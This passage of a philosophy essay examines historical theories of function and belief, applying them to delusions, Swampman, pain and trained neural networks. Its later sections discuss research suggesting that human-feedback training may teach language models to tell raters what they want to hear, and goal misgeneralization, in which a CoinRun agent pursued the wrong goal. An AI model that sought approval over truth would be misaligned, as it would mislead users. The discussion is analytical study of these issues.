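| The belief-forming mechanisms are also abnormally faulty | malfunctioning belief (directly) | malfunctioning belief |

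They describe the first situation differently, but would agree about the second if it arose. Sullivan-Bissett claims only that the evidence so far gives us no good reason to think that monothematic delusions are examples of the second, not that it never arises. The state is a belief in every cell of the table, so the dispute about malfunction doesn't affect what kind of state it is. The dispute could affect treatment, because if the belief-forming mechanisms are sound, it may be better to work on the patient's circumstances or on how he relates to his experiences.

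### Bad beliefs and ill people

Some critics accept that delusions are beliefs but doubt that evolution can explain what is wrong with them. Ohlhorst (2022), in *Delusions & Beliefs: a knowledge-first approach*, argues that what helps us survive need not be what makes a belief good as a belief. For example, selection favoured mechanisms that make us treat snakes and spiders as dangerous, even though these mechanisms are unreliable in many places. If so, a delusion that fails to do what selection favoured is biologically defective, but not necessarily defective by the standards we use to judge beliefs.

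Ohlhorst suggests combining Miyazono's theory with the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge is more basic than belief. On this view, every belief is an attempt at knowledge, and a delusion is an attempt that fails particularly badly because of a defect in the mechanisms that should produce knowledge.

Ohlhorst is right that a belief can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. But the historical test is meant to determine whether a state is a belief, and it can do that without explaining why we ought to believe what is true or well supported. The appeal to knowledge does not help identify what is special about delusions either, since no false belief is knowledge. To distinguish a delusion from a simple mistake, Ohlhorst still relies on the defects that Miyazono describes, and Sullivan-Bissett questions whether those are defects in the belief-forming mechanisms.

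Miyazono also argues, adapting Wakefield's definition of disorder, that delusions are pathological because they involve harmful malfunctions. Bortolotti doubts that the harm always comes from the delusion. It may come from an earlier trauma that led to the delusion, or from how other people treat someone who talks about it. Losing a delusion doesn't always make life easier either, since some people become severely depressed as they realise that their beliefs were delusions.

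Bortolotti concludes that we should judge pathology by how well the whole person can manage her life rather than by any single belief, because the same belief may help one person and hinder another. This is a good objection to Miyazono's account of illness, but it doesn't count against his view that delusions are beliefs. The man who thought he had no organs illustrates both points. His delusion seems to have interacted with his other beliefs as a belief would, and he was most distressed by a conclusion he could not have reached without his beliefs about heaven.

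## Judging states that have no history

On the historical test, a patient's delusion can be a belief partly because of his ancestors. In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson described a creature with no ancestors. He imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, moves into Davidson's house, and seems to recognise his friends and write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

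Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts, means nothing by his words, and can't recognise anyone, because he has never met anyone. Millikan had described a similar case in 1984, in which randomly moving molecules form your exact double. She too held that the double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears. Davidson's reason was that the replica has no personal past, whereas Millikan's was mainly that it has no evolutionary past, as she explains in *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 1996).

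### What the historical test implies

The double's heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood, because it satisfies neither clause of Millikan's short definition of a proper function. It matches earlier hearts only by coincidence, so it isn't a copy of them, and no device with a function produced it. Millikan adds that when the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no function either.

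The same goes for whatever state makes Swampman say that it is raining. No mechanism in him has the function of producing or using beliefs, which has three consequences:

- The state has no function.
- It can't malfunction or misfunction, since both are failures to perform a function.
- It isn't a belief, if a belief is a state with the function of a belief.

Millikan accepts all of this. If Swampman's brain would make good soup for cannibals, she writes, that is as much its function as thinking.

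Alan Davies, a teacher, took his wife for an impostor. His state was false and may have come from damaged mechanisms, but on the historical test it can still be a belief. When Swampman sees rain and opens an umbrella, his state responds to evidence, fits with his other states and guides what he does. It plays the causal role of a belief perfectly, but on the same test it isn't one, because it has no history. Likewise, if the organ that pumps his blood stopped, he would die as anyone would, but his death would not count as being caused by a defective heart.

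At his first moment, Swampman has no history at all, not even the history of training that an artificial neural network has. But on historical theories that let learning create functions, such as Dretske's and Garson's, he may start to acquire them on his first day. On theories that don't require ancestors, such as those of Cummins and Nanay, his heart can have the function of pumping from the start.

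Anyone who thinks Swampman has beliefs must also explain what they are about. He treats Davidson's wife as his own, but he would treat a perfect lookalike the same way. Millikan argues that Swampman's present dispositions can't settle which woman he has in mind, because we would first have to decide which possible encounters count. If we may imagine moving people around, a lookalike in Australia is as relevant as the woman in the house. Davidson's thoughts are about his wife because of his past with her. The argument is strong for thoughts about particular people, but weaker for a thought that the ground is wet.

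### Fool's gold and Swampcow

Millikan's first reply to those who think the double obviously has functions is to compare it to fool's gold. Fluent English speakers have mistaken fool's gold for gold, and the double's heart would likewise show enough signs of purpose to deceive even experts. Complex abilities are a reliable sign of function because nothing in the real world has come close to such complexity without a history of selection. But they aren't what gives something a function, just as turning litmus paper red isn't what makes something an acid.

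The comparison with fool's gold explains how our intuitions about Swampman could be mistaken, but it doesn't show that they are. A chemist can find a present difference between fool's gold and gold, but no examination of Swampman's brain would distinguish it from Davidson's. We therefore need some other reason to think the difference in their pasts matters.

Neander draws a comparison with biology in "Swampman Meets Swampcow" (1996). Biologists define species by descent, so if an exact duplicate of a cow came from a swamp, it would not be a cow, and Swampman would not be a human being. Neander argues that philosophers should not correct the biologists' definition. Millikan agrees about species but asks what depends on using the word this way, since the dispute might be merely verbal.

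The swampcow case shows that membership of some kinds depends on descent, but it doesn't show that belief is one of them. Swampcow would still turn grass into nutrients, and most people would readily call that digestion. A historical theorist therefore has to show that being a belief depends on history, as being a cow does, rather than on current activity, as digestion does.

### Is belief like water, or like a species?

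Millikan's own argument uses *real kinds*, whose members resemble one another for a reason, so what we learn about some is a fairly reliable guide to the rest. Davidson and Swampman belong to one real kind because they have the same inner constitution. Davidson and you belong to another, the human species, whose members are alike because their genes are copied from a common pool and selection removes many harmful mutations. According to Millikan, no real kind narrower than *physical object* includes both you and Swampman, so we cannot use human psychology to draw conclusions about him.

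One reply is that humans generally have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one, and so Swampman probably does too. Millikan accepts the conclusion but points out that it follows only by logic, because no causal process connects Swampman with humans in general. She is right that swamp creatures as such don't form a scientific kind, but a doctor who knew how Swampman was built would still have good reason to expect a human dose of anaesthetic to work on him.

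Papineau has defended the historical view by comparing belief to water. On his view, a state that behaved like a belief but had no history of selection would not be a belief, just as a liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't made of H₂O would not be water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories "real nature" theories. On these theories, being able to recognise beliefs doesn't make us experts on what they fundamentally are.

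The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that mental content is not like water. Being made of H₂O is what makes something water, because the molecular structure explains the features by which we recognise water, such as its being a liquid. Water also covers 71 per cent of the Earth's surface, but that isn't what makes it water. The present structure of the brain, rather than a history of selection, explains in this way what a belief does now, and Swampman's brain has the same structure as that of the person he duplicates.

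Papineau replied in 2022 that Schulte is asking for the wrong explanation. What makes something a member of a kind has to explain why the kind's typical features occur together across the kind, but it need not explain why each member has them. Molecular structure explains why the typical features of water occur together, and common descent does the same for tigers. Animals that catch insects in flight, such as swallows, bats and dragonflies, have sharp senses, agility and large mouths because similar selection pressures shaped them separately.

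Papineau thinks representation is like this third case. Systems that represent things have evolved many times, and he lists features that they tend to share:

- Inner states stand in for outside conditions and prompt suitable behaviour.
- A range of such states corresponds to a range of related conditions.
- The system can detect the same condition from varied cues, as a monkey can recognise a leopard from different angles.
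- Intermediate states, for example for edges and distances, help to produce the ones that guide behaviour.
- Learning adjusts the whole system.

He argues that these features occur together because selection repeatedly favoured animals that fitted their behaviour to their circumstances. That shared selection is what makes something a representation, so Swampman has no representations.

This answers Schulte's demand for something inside the state, but it doesn't clearly show that history is essential. Suppose lightning produced a duplicate swallow that spent its evenings catching flies. We might agree that it wasn't a swallow, but Papineau also has to deny that it belongs with the animals that catch insects in flight. Selection brought sharp senses and agility together because an animal needs both to catch flies, so perhaps the task unites the kind, and the duplicate performs that task. Swampman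 likewise fits his behaviour to his circumstances.

Schulte himself suggests a different defence. Our everyday idea of a belief includes a standard that true beliefs meet and false ones don't, and a history of selection could explain where that standard comes from. Papineau answers that rival theories can also distinguish true beliefs from false ones.

### Sending Swampman to the laboratory

Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, agrees that Swampman is not a counterexample to the historical view, because nobody has shown that Swampman's states belong to the kind that scientists study. Richmond instead uses Swampman to find out what scientific explanations rely on.

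His model is a familiar sort of experiment. If an animal performs a task just as well, and in the same way, after losing part of its brain, that part was probably not contributing to the task. Similarly, it would be silly to object to Ewert's experiments with toads that cardboard isn't a real worm. Richmond proposes to remove Swampman's history in the same spirit:

1. Send Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman, washed and dressed, to another, without telling either which man it has.
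2. Ask both laboratories to explain how their subject remembers, navigates and tells things apart.
3. Compare the results.

Richmond expects the two laboratories to use the same methods, attribute the same representations and succeed equally well. If so, their explanations don't depend on a history of selection. And if a scientific kind should be defined by what it contributes to explanations, as historical theorists themselves say, history should not be part of the definition of representation.

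Such an experiment can mislead if something else compensates for the missing part, but Richmond can't find anything in the second laboratory that would do so. Some historical theorists might object that a morning's learning has already given Swampman a short history, and Richmond responds by changing the case so that Swampman goes to the laboratory sooner.

The argument is persuasive for states that work. But suppose lightning had copied a man with the Capgras delusion. Researchers in both laboratories could find the weak emotional response to familiar faces, and both groups would probably report that something was broken. Those in the second laboratory would say so because they thought the copy was an ordinary human being. If they learnt the truth, they could still say that he differed from most people and might benefit from treatment. Richmond cites the philosopher Louise Antony's remark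 that an oncologist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp. But the researchers could no longer cite his history as a reason to say that his brain was *supposed* to work differently. Richmond's case therefore leaves room for history in judging failures, even if it isn't needed to explain successes.

The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* proposes a way for mental states to have purposes without ancestors. It holds that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can understand them well as optimised to match the world, just as we can explain a chess grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. This works for Swampman because his thoughts mostly match the world. The proposal would be harder to apply to a state that had never matched anything or guided any action.

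### The first of its line

Historical theorists often say that Swampman doesn't threaten their theory because he is imaginary. Papineau has conceded that enough actual cases would threaten it. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been plenty of actual cases.

A small sea creature might acquire a new inner state through a random mutation. The state occurs when a predator is near and makes the creature retreat, so the creature lives longer and has many offspring that inherit the state. In the offspring, the state has a history of selection, though only one generation long. On the historical view, it can therefore represent predators in the offspring but represented nothing in their parent, even though it occurred in the same circumstances and had the same effects.

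Every type of representation must have had a first owner like this. Peters adds that gradual evolution doesn't remove the problem, because some representation still had to be first, even if it differed only slightly from what came before. He also reports Graham Macdonald's worry that if the parent's state didn't represent predators, then representing predators can't have helped the parent survive, and it is hard to see how selection for representing could begin.

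Historical theorists have an answer to Macdonald, since they accept that the first organ to pump blood didn't have the function of pumping. Selection favoured the sea creature's state because it occurred near predators and caused a retreat. On the historical view, a later state represents predators partly because selection favoured earlier ones for doing this. The parent therefore had every ability that its offspring had.

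The result is also easier to accept than the one about Swampman. The first owner lacks only one representation, probably a very simple one, and its older mechanisms still have their functions. New thoughts don't raise the problem if old mechanisms produce them, as when Nadia first believed there was a heron on the trampoline. But Peters is right that the historical view denies representations to some real creatures that behave just like others that have them.

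### Does the double feel pain?

The blog post *Swampman* distinguishes three questions about the double: whether its parts have functions, whether any of its states are about things, and whether it has feelings. This distinction helps because someone could deny that its parts have functions but accept that it has feelings. The post also reports that Lycan wanted philosophers to stop mentioning Swampman because people's intuitions about him diverge.

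Suppose Swampman puts his hand on a hot stove, screams and pulls it away. Dretske's theory implies that he felt nothing, for the following reasons:

1. The qualities we experience are properties that the experience represents things as having, as Dretske argues in *Experience as Representation*. A burning feeling, for example, would be a matter of representing one's hand in a certain way.
2. Experiences represent things because of inherited functions. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske connects functions acquired through learning with thoughts instead.
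3. Swampman has inherited nothing, so he has no experiences and feels no pain.

A few days of learning would not make Swampman conscious, because on this theory experience requires inherited functions, which learning can't supply. Peters reports that Dretske accepted that Swampman is not conscious. Michael Tye, who has a similar theory, at first held that Swampman is conscious but later agreed with Dretske.

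Tye suggested in 1998 that a creature nobody designed could still have experiences. Its states would represent whatever they track in surroundings where the creature does well. Peters objects with the example of a creature that wastes energy avoiding a harmless, slithery animal. If those animals then catch a disease that is deadly to the creature, avoiding them starts to benefit it. On Tye's suggestion, the creature's state may now acquire content and become conscious, although nothing inside the creature has changed.

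The epidemic raised a similar problem for the population test. The historical test avoids that problem, but it makes pain depend on ancestors instead. If Davidson had survived the lightning and touched the same stove as Swampman, their nerves would have responded in the same way and both would have screamed, so it is very hard to believe that only one of them would have been hurt.

Peters also argues that such theories leave pain with no effect on behaviour. If the first creature with the right sort of state felt nothing, but its offspring felt pain and pulled away in exactly the same way, the feeling seems to make no difference. We would then have no explanation of why pain evolved. Dretske held that natural selection can make information-carrying states conscious by selecting them. That may explain where consciousness comes from on his theory, but it doesn't explain how feeling pain helps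 make a creature pull away.

Human pain may not have the function Dretske's theory needs. Casser disputes the common assumption that pain's function is to inform an organism about damage to its body. He finds no biological evidence that selection originally favoured pain for this reason, or that pain contributes to fitness in this way now. He adds that the nervous system systematically modifies pain in ways that keep it from being mainly a source of information.

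The better view seems to be that history can determine what a pain is for, but not whether it hurts. A historical theorist can accept this and still hold that whether a state is a belief depends on its history. For pain, the theorist could either give up the historical test or keep it and admit that a state can hurt terribly without being a pain by that test.

### Pain and moral concern

On the second option, knowing whether a state is a pain doesn't tell us whether it matters morally. The philosopher Jeff McMahan uses the term "status-conferring intrinsic property" for an intrinsic property that gives its possessor a certain moral status. An intrinsic property depends only on the individual itself, so having the right ancestors isn't one. If suffering matters because of how it feels to the sufferer, Swampman's suffering matters as much as anyone's.

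| Case | Pain on the historical test? | Does it hurt? | Is there suffering to relieve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's burn | yes | yes | yes |
| Swampman's burn | no | yes, unless a theory like Dretske's is right | yes, if it hurts |
| A state of the pain system that fails to hurt | yes, but defective | no | no |

A doctor treating Swampman's burn would have good reason to give him an anaesthetic even if she found Dretske's theory plausible, because wasting a dose if the theory is true would be less bad than leaving him in agony if it is false.

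The last case in the table is the reverse of Swampman's. If a heart that can't pump is still a heart, it seems that a pain that can't hurt could still be a pain. Dretske rejects this in *The Epistemology of Pain* because he holds that nobody can be in pain without feeling it, so a person too distracted to notice a headache has no headache while distracted. Someone who calls the unfelt state a pain should still not conclude that the person in that state is suffering. Lewis's madman is a different case because he does feel pain.

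Pain asymbolia is a harder case. *Painful Reasons* counts it among the "disassociation cases" that representational theories of pain have to address. People with asymbolia sincerely report pain, and their states are pains by the historical test, but they don't seem to mind them. If pain is bad for people only because they mind it, people with asymbolia may have little suffering to relieve.

Something can still be wrong when a person isn't suffering. Casser describes Miss C., who never felt pain and died young. She accidentally bit off the tip of her tongue and suffered third-degree burns. Painkillers would have been no use to her, but she badly needed protection from injuries she couldn't feel.

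## Finding functions in a trained neural network

An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, has no biological ancestors. Unlike Swampman, however, it has a history, because it was formed by a long series of small adjustments. Whether that history can give functions to the network's internal states depends on what the adjustments involve.

### How training changes a network

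Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit, which a bank uses to score loan applicants. It has ten layers of 128 units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer above, does a simple calculation and passes the result down. Each connection between units has a *weight*, a number that determines how much that input counts.

At first the weights suit no particular task. The programmers then feed in applications that human assessors have already scored, and measure how far the network's scores are from the assessors' using a formula called the *loss*. After each round, the training program changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Cappelen and Dever point out that with different data, the same program might have ended up identifying people's favourite films.

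The usual method is *gradient descent*. For each weight, the program calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if the weight went up a little. It then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount equal to the slope times a small number called the *learning rate*.

Suppose a unit has a single weight of 0.2 and multiplies its input by that weight. The input is 1, so the output is 0.2, but the target is 1. If the loss is the square of the error and the learning rate is 0.1, one update goes like this:

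- Loss: (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64
- Slope: −2 × (1 − 0.2) × 1 = −1.6
- New weight: 0.2 − 0.1 × (−1.6) = 0.36
- New loss: (1 − 0.36)² ≈ 0.41

Each further update on the same example removes a fifth of the remaining error. After twenty updates in all, the weight is about 0.99.

A large language model is a network that produces text, and it may have more than a hundred billion weights. Its training usually includes several stages:

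- **Pretraining.** The network receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The updates raise the probability of the one that actually came next.
- **Fine-tuning.** Engineers continue the training on chosen material, such as questions with good answers.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The network produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and the updates make highly rewarded outputs more likely. For chatbots, the reward often depends on people's judgements of the answers. Engineers usually count this as a form of fine-tuning.

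### Does this history give the unit a function?

The unit's weight went from 0.2 to 0.36 because a higher weight gives a lower loss. Stripes have the function of deterring flies because that effect explains why the stripes are there. The weight's effect on the loss likewise explains its value, which is a reason to think that the weight has a function too. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this reasoning to the weights of language models. They accept that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves each weight towards a lower loss, but they don't think this matters, because both processes establish a difference between normal and abnormal performance.

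They seem right that randomness isn't essential, but other differences are more serious. The update involved only one weight. No unit with a weight of 0.2 competed against a unit with a weight of 0.36, and the new weight was not a copy of an earlier one. A weight of 0.36 had also never lowered the loss before. The program calculated what a higher weight *would* do, whereas historical theories refer to what earlier items did.

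This last difference matters less as training continues. Once the weight is close to 1, it stays there because the output is already right, and if it fell to 0.7, further training would push it back up. By then, the weight's past effects help to explain why it keeps its value. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that learning from feedback can *stabilise* a feature because of its effects, and that the feature then has the function of producing those effects.

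The strong and weak theories that Buller distinguished, and the generalised theory that Garson defends, have different requirements:

| Theory | What it requires | Does adjusting one weight meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Earlier items did F, and selection favoured them over rivals for doing it | No, because the weight has no rivals and nothing copies it |
| Weak | The trait was heritable and helped its ancestors' fitness, with or without rivals | Only if each updated network counts as a descendant of the one before |
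| Generalised | The item outlasted or outreproduced others in a population because it did F | No, but a larger part of a network might meet it |

The weak theory is hard to apply to a network in training, because it is hard to say what fitness would be. Each version of the network takes its weights from the previous version with small corrections, which may count as inheritance. But each version has exactly one successor, whether its loss is high or low, so a low loss doesn't give it more descendants.

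The generalised theory does better with larger parts of a network. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network to do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. At first the network memorised the training examples and did badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method, and then the parts that had stored the memorised answers disappeared. One part of the network outlasted another, plausibly because of how it worked. Since both methods gave the right answers on the training examples, something besides accuracy on them must have favoured the general method, such as a penalty on large weights. To satisfy Garson's definition, the parts would also have to share a resource. Perhaps the remaining error is one, because error that one part removes can no longer drive changes in another.

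Even the strong theory may apply to finished networks. If engineers train several networks, keep the best and copy it onto thousands of computers, the chosen network has both rivals and copies. A weight in one of the copies then has ancestors, and it may exist partly because of what those ancestors did.

Millikan's production clause seems to give a historical theorist the best way to assign the unit a function, and it is simpler because it doesn't require weights to compete. Programmers have copied gradient descent from one project to the next because it produces weights that lower the loss. Gradient descent therefore has the function of producing such weights, and each weight can get a derived function from it, as Conley suggested a synapse could from the brain's pruning mechanism.

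But if that function were only to lower the loss, every weight in the network would have the same one. Fagerberg and Garson made a similar objection to saying that the heart, liver and lungs all have the function of keeping us alive. We also need to know what a particular unit does that lowers the loss, which requires examining the network.

### Does predicting words give functions directed at the world?

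In pretraining, a language model is trained only to predict the next piece of text, so the functions it acquires may concern only text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call predicting the next word the model's *proximate* function. They ask whether the model also has *ultimate* functions that concern the world, which it performs by predicting words.

They don't think it matters that such a model has no direct contact with the things people write about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written. This seems right, because a long causal chain can still lead back to uranium. The harder question is therefore what the training rewarded.

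One answer is that keeping track of the world can be a good way to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a network would predict a physics textbook better if it developed some grasp of the physics. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people can describe any situation in a huge number of ways, so a network needs much less capacity to track the situation than to memorise the descriptions. Training will therefore tend to favour states that track situations.

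The main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate program whose only input is the network's internal activity. The probe predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent.

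A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information, because the probe might have computed the board from traces of the moves. To test this, researchers changed the network's internal activity so that a square switched from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. They also left out of training all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the network did just as well on those games as on the others.

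On the historical view, these states may have the function of tracking the board, because tracking it helped the network predict legal moves. But an Othello board is an unusually easy part of the world to track, since the list of moves completely determines it. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the rules of Othello to a grammar, which allows some moves and not others. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining to produce world-directed functions only in limited domains.

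Ordinary text can be wrong. For example, many people have written that the colour red enrages bulls, although bulls react to the movement of the cape. A network predicting the next word in such a sentence will have a lower loss if it expects "red". Pretraining therefore rewards tracking the facts only when writers get them right, and otherwise rewards tracking what they write. For most subjects, it is unclear whether a state has the function of tracking the world or only of tracking what people say about it.

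Williams (2025) raises a related difficulty in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Researchers have found that words for similar colours produce similar activity in some language models, so the activity is arranged partly like the colours themselves. But such correspondences are easy to find, and some are coincidences. Others may exist only because the network mirrors patterns in text, which mirror the world.

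Williams argues that a correspondence can make a state represent something only if the system exploits the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. He thinks there is a serious possibility that text-only models do this with real-world structures. A historical theorist would have to add that training determines which task counts. If the task is only to predict text, the network may succeed because it matches patterns in text, whether or not it also matches the colours.

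Researchers have found that large networks with different designs and data develop similar internal arrangements. Some attribute this to the networks all converging on the structure of reality, a view called the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that similarity between networks doesn't determine what any of their states represent. They also report a later study in which much of the similarity disappeared once the researchers corrected for chance matches, which become more common as networks grow.

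Landau and Keren don't rule out representation in language models. They accept Shea's view that functions can come from learning and stabilisation as well as from evolution. But they want researchers to examine what a state does in a particular task and which later parts of the network, which Millikan would call its consumers, use it. The Othello experiments partly do this, because altering the state changed what later parts of the network did. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a direct link between representations and things in the world is what matters, but says the problem is still unsolved.

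In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that language models have states with content in the way minds do, but argues that the words they produce can still be meaningful because those words belong to an existing language. He draws on Millikan's theory of language, among others. On her theory, the word "heron" has a function because of its history among speakers, and it had that history before anyone trained a network.

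If Grindrod is right, a chatbot's sentence can be about herons even if pretraining gave none of its internal states a function that concerns herons. But he also mentions the familiar view that reproducing a sentence's sounds, as a parrot can, isn't enough to use it meaningfully. His account leaves the present question open, because a sentence can be about herons without anything inside the network being a belief about them.

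### What later training adds

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's description, the model gives several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by standards such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. The developers then train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these rankings. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

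Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on human preferences is the clearest way for a language model to acquire functions that concern the world. If people prefer true answers, the training favours internal states that help the model give them, and those states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. A model can have the function of getting references right even if it sometimes invents one.

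But the raters can reward only what they *judge* to be true. A rater who thinks that red enrages bulls will prefer the false answer, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the second phase of training as teaching the model "to tell people what they want to hear". So the states this phase favours might have the function of tracking what raters approve of rather than what is true.

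The dispute over what the toad represents was similar, since healthy toads turn towards cardboard strips as well as worms. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that truth explains much of the raters' approval, just as food explains why turning towards worm-like things helped toads. This is plausible where raters can check the answers, but there is much less reason to say that training rewarded truth where they can't check and approve of a confident falsehood as much as the truth.

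Butlin thinks reinforcement learning can give a system goals as well as functions. He distinguishes functions, which parts of a system can have, from goals, which belong to the whole system. In AlexNet, an image classifier, pictures of pandas produce an internal pattern that causes the output "panda". Training stabilised this pattern, so it has a function. But AlexNet has no goals in Butlin's sense. Its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it could not have learnt to give an answer because of what that answer would lead to.

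DQN, a network that learnt to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, differs because its moves affect what happens next. Suppose a move scores nothing but leads to a position from which DQN expects to score 10. If future points count 90 per cent as much as present ones, the move is worth 9, and the training program raises DQN's estimate of the move's value towards 9. A move can therefore become more likely because of the later rewards it makes possible. Butlin holds that a system has goals only if this kind of sensitivity to later rewards shaped its behaviour.

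On this view, pretraining alone doesn't give a language model goals, because during pretraining its predictions don't affect the text it receives next. The model may write like someone with a goal because people with goals wrote its training data. Butlin similarly says that a network that learns to copy DQN's moves from examples would have no goals, even if it played exactly as DQN does, because its own training didn't depend on the results of the moves.

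Reinforcement learning could change this for a chatbot. Each word the chatbot writes becomes part of the input for the next, so if the reward depends on the whole answer, training can favour an early word for what it makes possible later. The chatbot then seems to meet Butlin's conditions for having a goal. But its goal may be to earn approval rather than to be honest, for the same reason that its internal states may track approval rather than truth.

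### What the designers intended and what training rewarded

The bank wants SmartCredit to measure how likely people are to repay a loan, but training rewarded it for matching the scores that human assessors had given in the past. The two differ if the assessors were biased. Suppose that Lucie, an applicant, deserves a score of 600, but the assessors marked everyone from her district down by 50 points. Giving her 550 would then be what training rewarded, while the bank intended the network to give her 600.

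The network as a whole could plausibly get its functions from its designers' intentions. A newly invented can opener is for opening cans even if it has never opened one, because its inventor meant it to. By the same reasoning, SmartCredit is for measuring creditworthiness. Anyone who says that it treated Lucie wrongly can appeal to that purpose without knowing anything about its weights.

Intentions help less in identifying the functions of the network's parts. Lucie points to 13,483, a number produced by one unit in the middle of the network, and asks what it means. The bank can't tell her, because nobody designed that unit to do anything specific. The designers chose the data and the loss, and training determined what each unit does. If a group of units responds to Lucie's district and lowers her score, it does so because this brought the network's scores closer to the assessors' during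 training. Its function, if it has one, is to lower the scores of people from that district, even though the bank would be horrified to learn of it.

The conflict remains even with the production clause. Programmers in general reuse gradient descent because it lowers whatever loss they choose, and the biased units help to lower it. But this bank used gradient descent to measure creditworthiness, and the biased units undermine that purpose.

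Historical theorists can accept that both functions are real. In an example of Millikan's that Garson reports, the phrase "pass the salt" has the function of getting a hearer to pass the salt, but a speaker who uses it sarcastically also gives it a contrary function. Likewise, SmartCredit can fail by the bank's standard while the units responsible do what training favoured them for. Saying that "the system malfunctioned" would hide this difference, and someone who looked for a broken part would not find one.

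### When training stops rewarding something

Developers often train a network again after it has acquired its functions. Suppose the unit from the worked example now has a weight of 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. What happens to its function depends on the training that follows.

**The new training rewards the opposite.** If the target for the same input becomes 0, each update cuts the weight by a fifth, so it falls to about 0.11 after ten updates. The structure that performed the old function is nearly gone. Similarly, DQN loses its ability to play one game when its developers train it on another. Hardly anything that made it a player of the first game is left, so it isn't a malfunctioning player of that game.

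**The new training doesn't involve the weight.** If the input is now always 0, the output is 0 whatever the weight is. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is therefore 0, and the weight stays at 1 however long training continues. Garson describes the traditional theory as requiring that selection favoured the trait *recently*, and the new training doesn't favour this weight. The cave fish's useless eyes suggest that the weight will eventually lose its function.

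But eyes that selection no longer favours usually decay as harmful mutations build up in the lineage, whereas a stored weight doesn't decay by itself. The original training is still the best explanation of why the weight is 1, and the unit would work perfectly if inputs of 1 returned. It therefore seems better to say that the weight keeps its function but has no occasion to perform it.

Developers often freeze a network's weights before they release it, ending its training. Butlin argues that a system with goals keeps them when this happens, because its outputs still result from the same learning. The network should also keep its functions, however old it gets, because no later training has replaced the training that explains its weights.

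**The new training cancels the old effect without fully removing its cause.** Suppose a second weight, starting at 0, also contributes to the output. The input to both weights is 1, and the target is now 0. Gradient descent lowers both weights equally, the first from 1 to 0.5 and the second from 0 to −0.5. The output is now 0, but half of the original weight remains.

If damage then removed the second weight, the output would rise to 0.5. This would be a malfunction of the pair, even though it would bring the output closer to what the first training rewarded. The first weight is 0.5 rather than 1 because the later training rewarded an output of 0, and the two weights together now have the function of producing that output. The rise therefore would not show that the first weight had kept its old function and was performing it again.

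## Judging whether a network's failed state is still a goal or a belief

If training can give functions to a network's states, those states can also fail to perform them. It is often hard to say what has failed, because the same behaviour may count as failure at one task and success at another. The standard example is an agent that learnt to play the simple video game CoinRun.

### An agent that runs past the coin

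In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the network on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The network still dodged the obstacles and got to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

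*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

The agent still picks up many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with their own scoring method, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. They suggest that the agent did slightly better only because it had learnt to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

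In a further test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "move to the wall". They also examined the *critic*, a part of the network that estimates future reward and helps to train the part that chooses moves. Its estimates were highest just before the end wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

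More varied training largely prevents the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

### Has the agent failed to get the coin or succeeded in going right?

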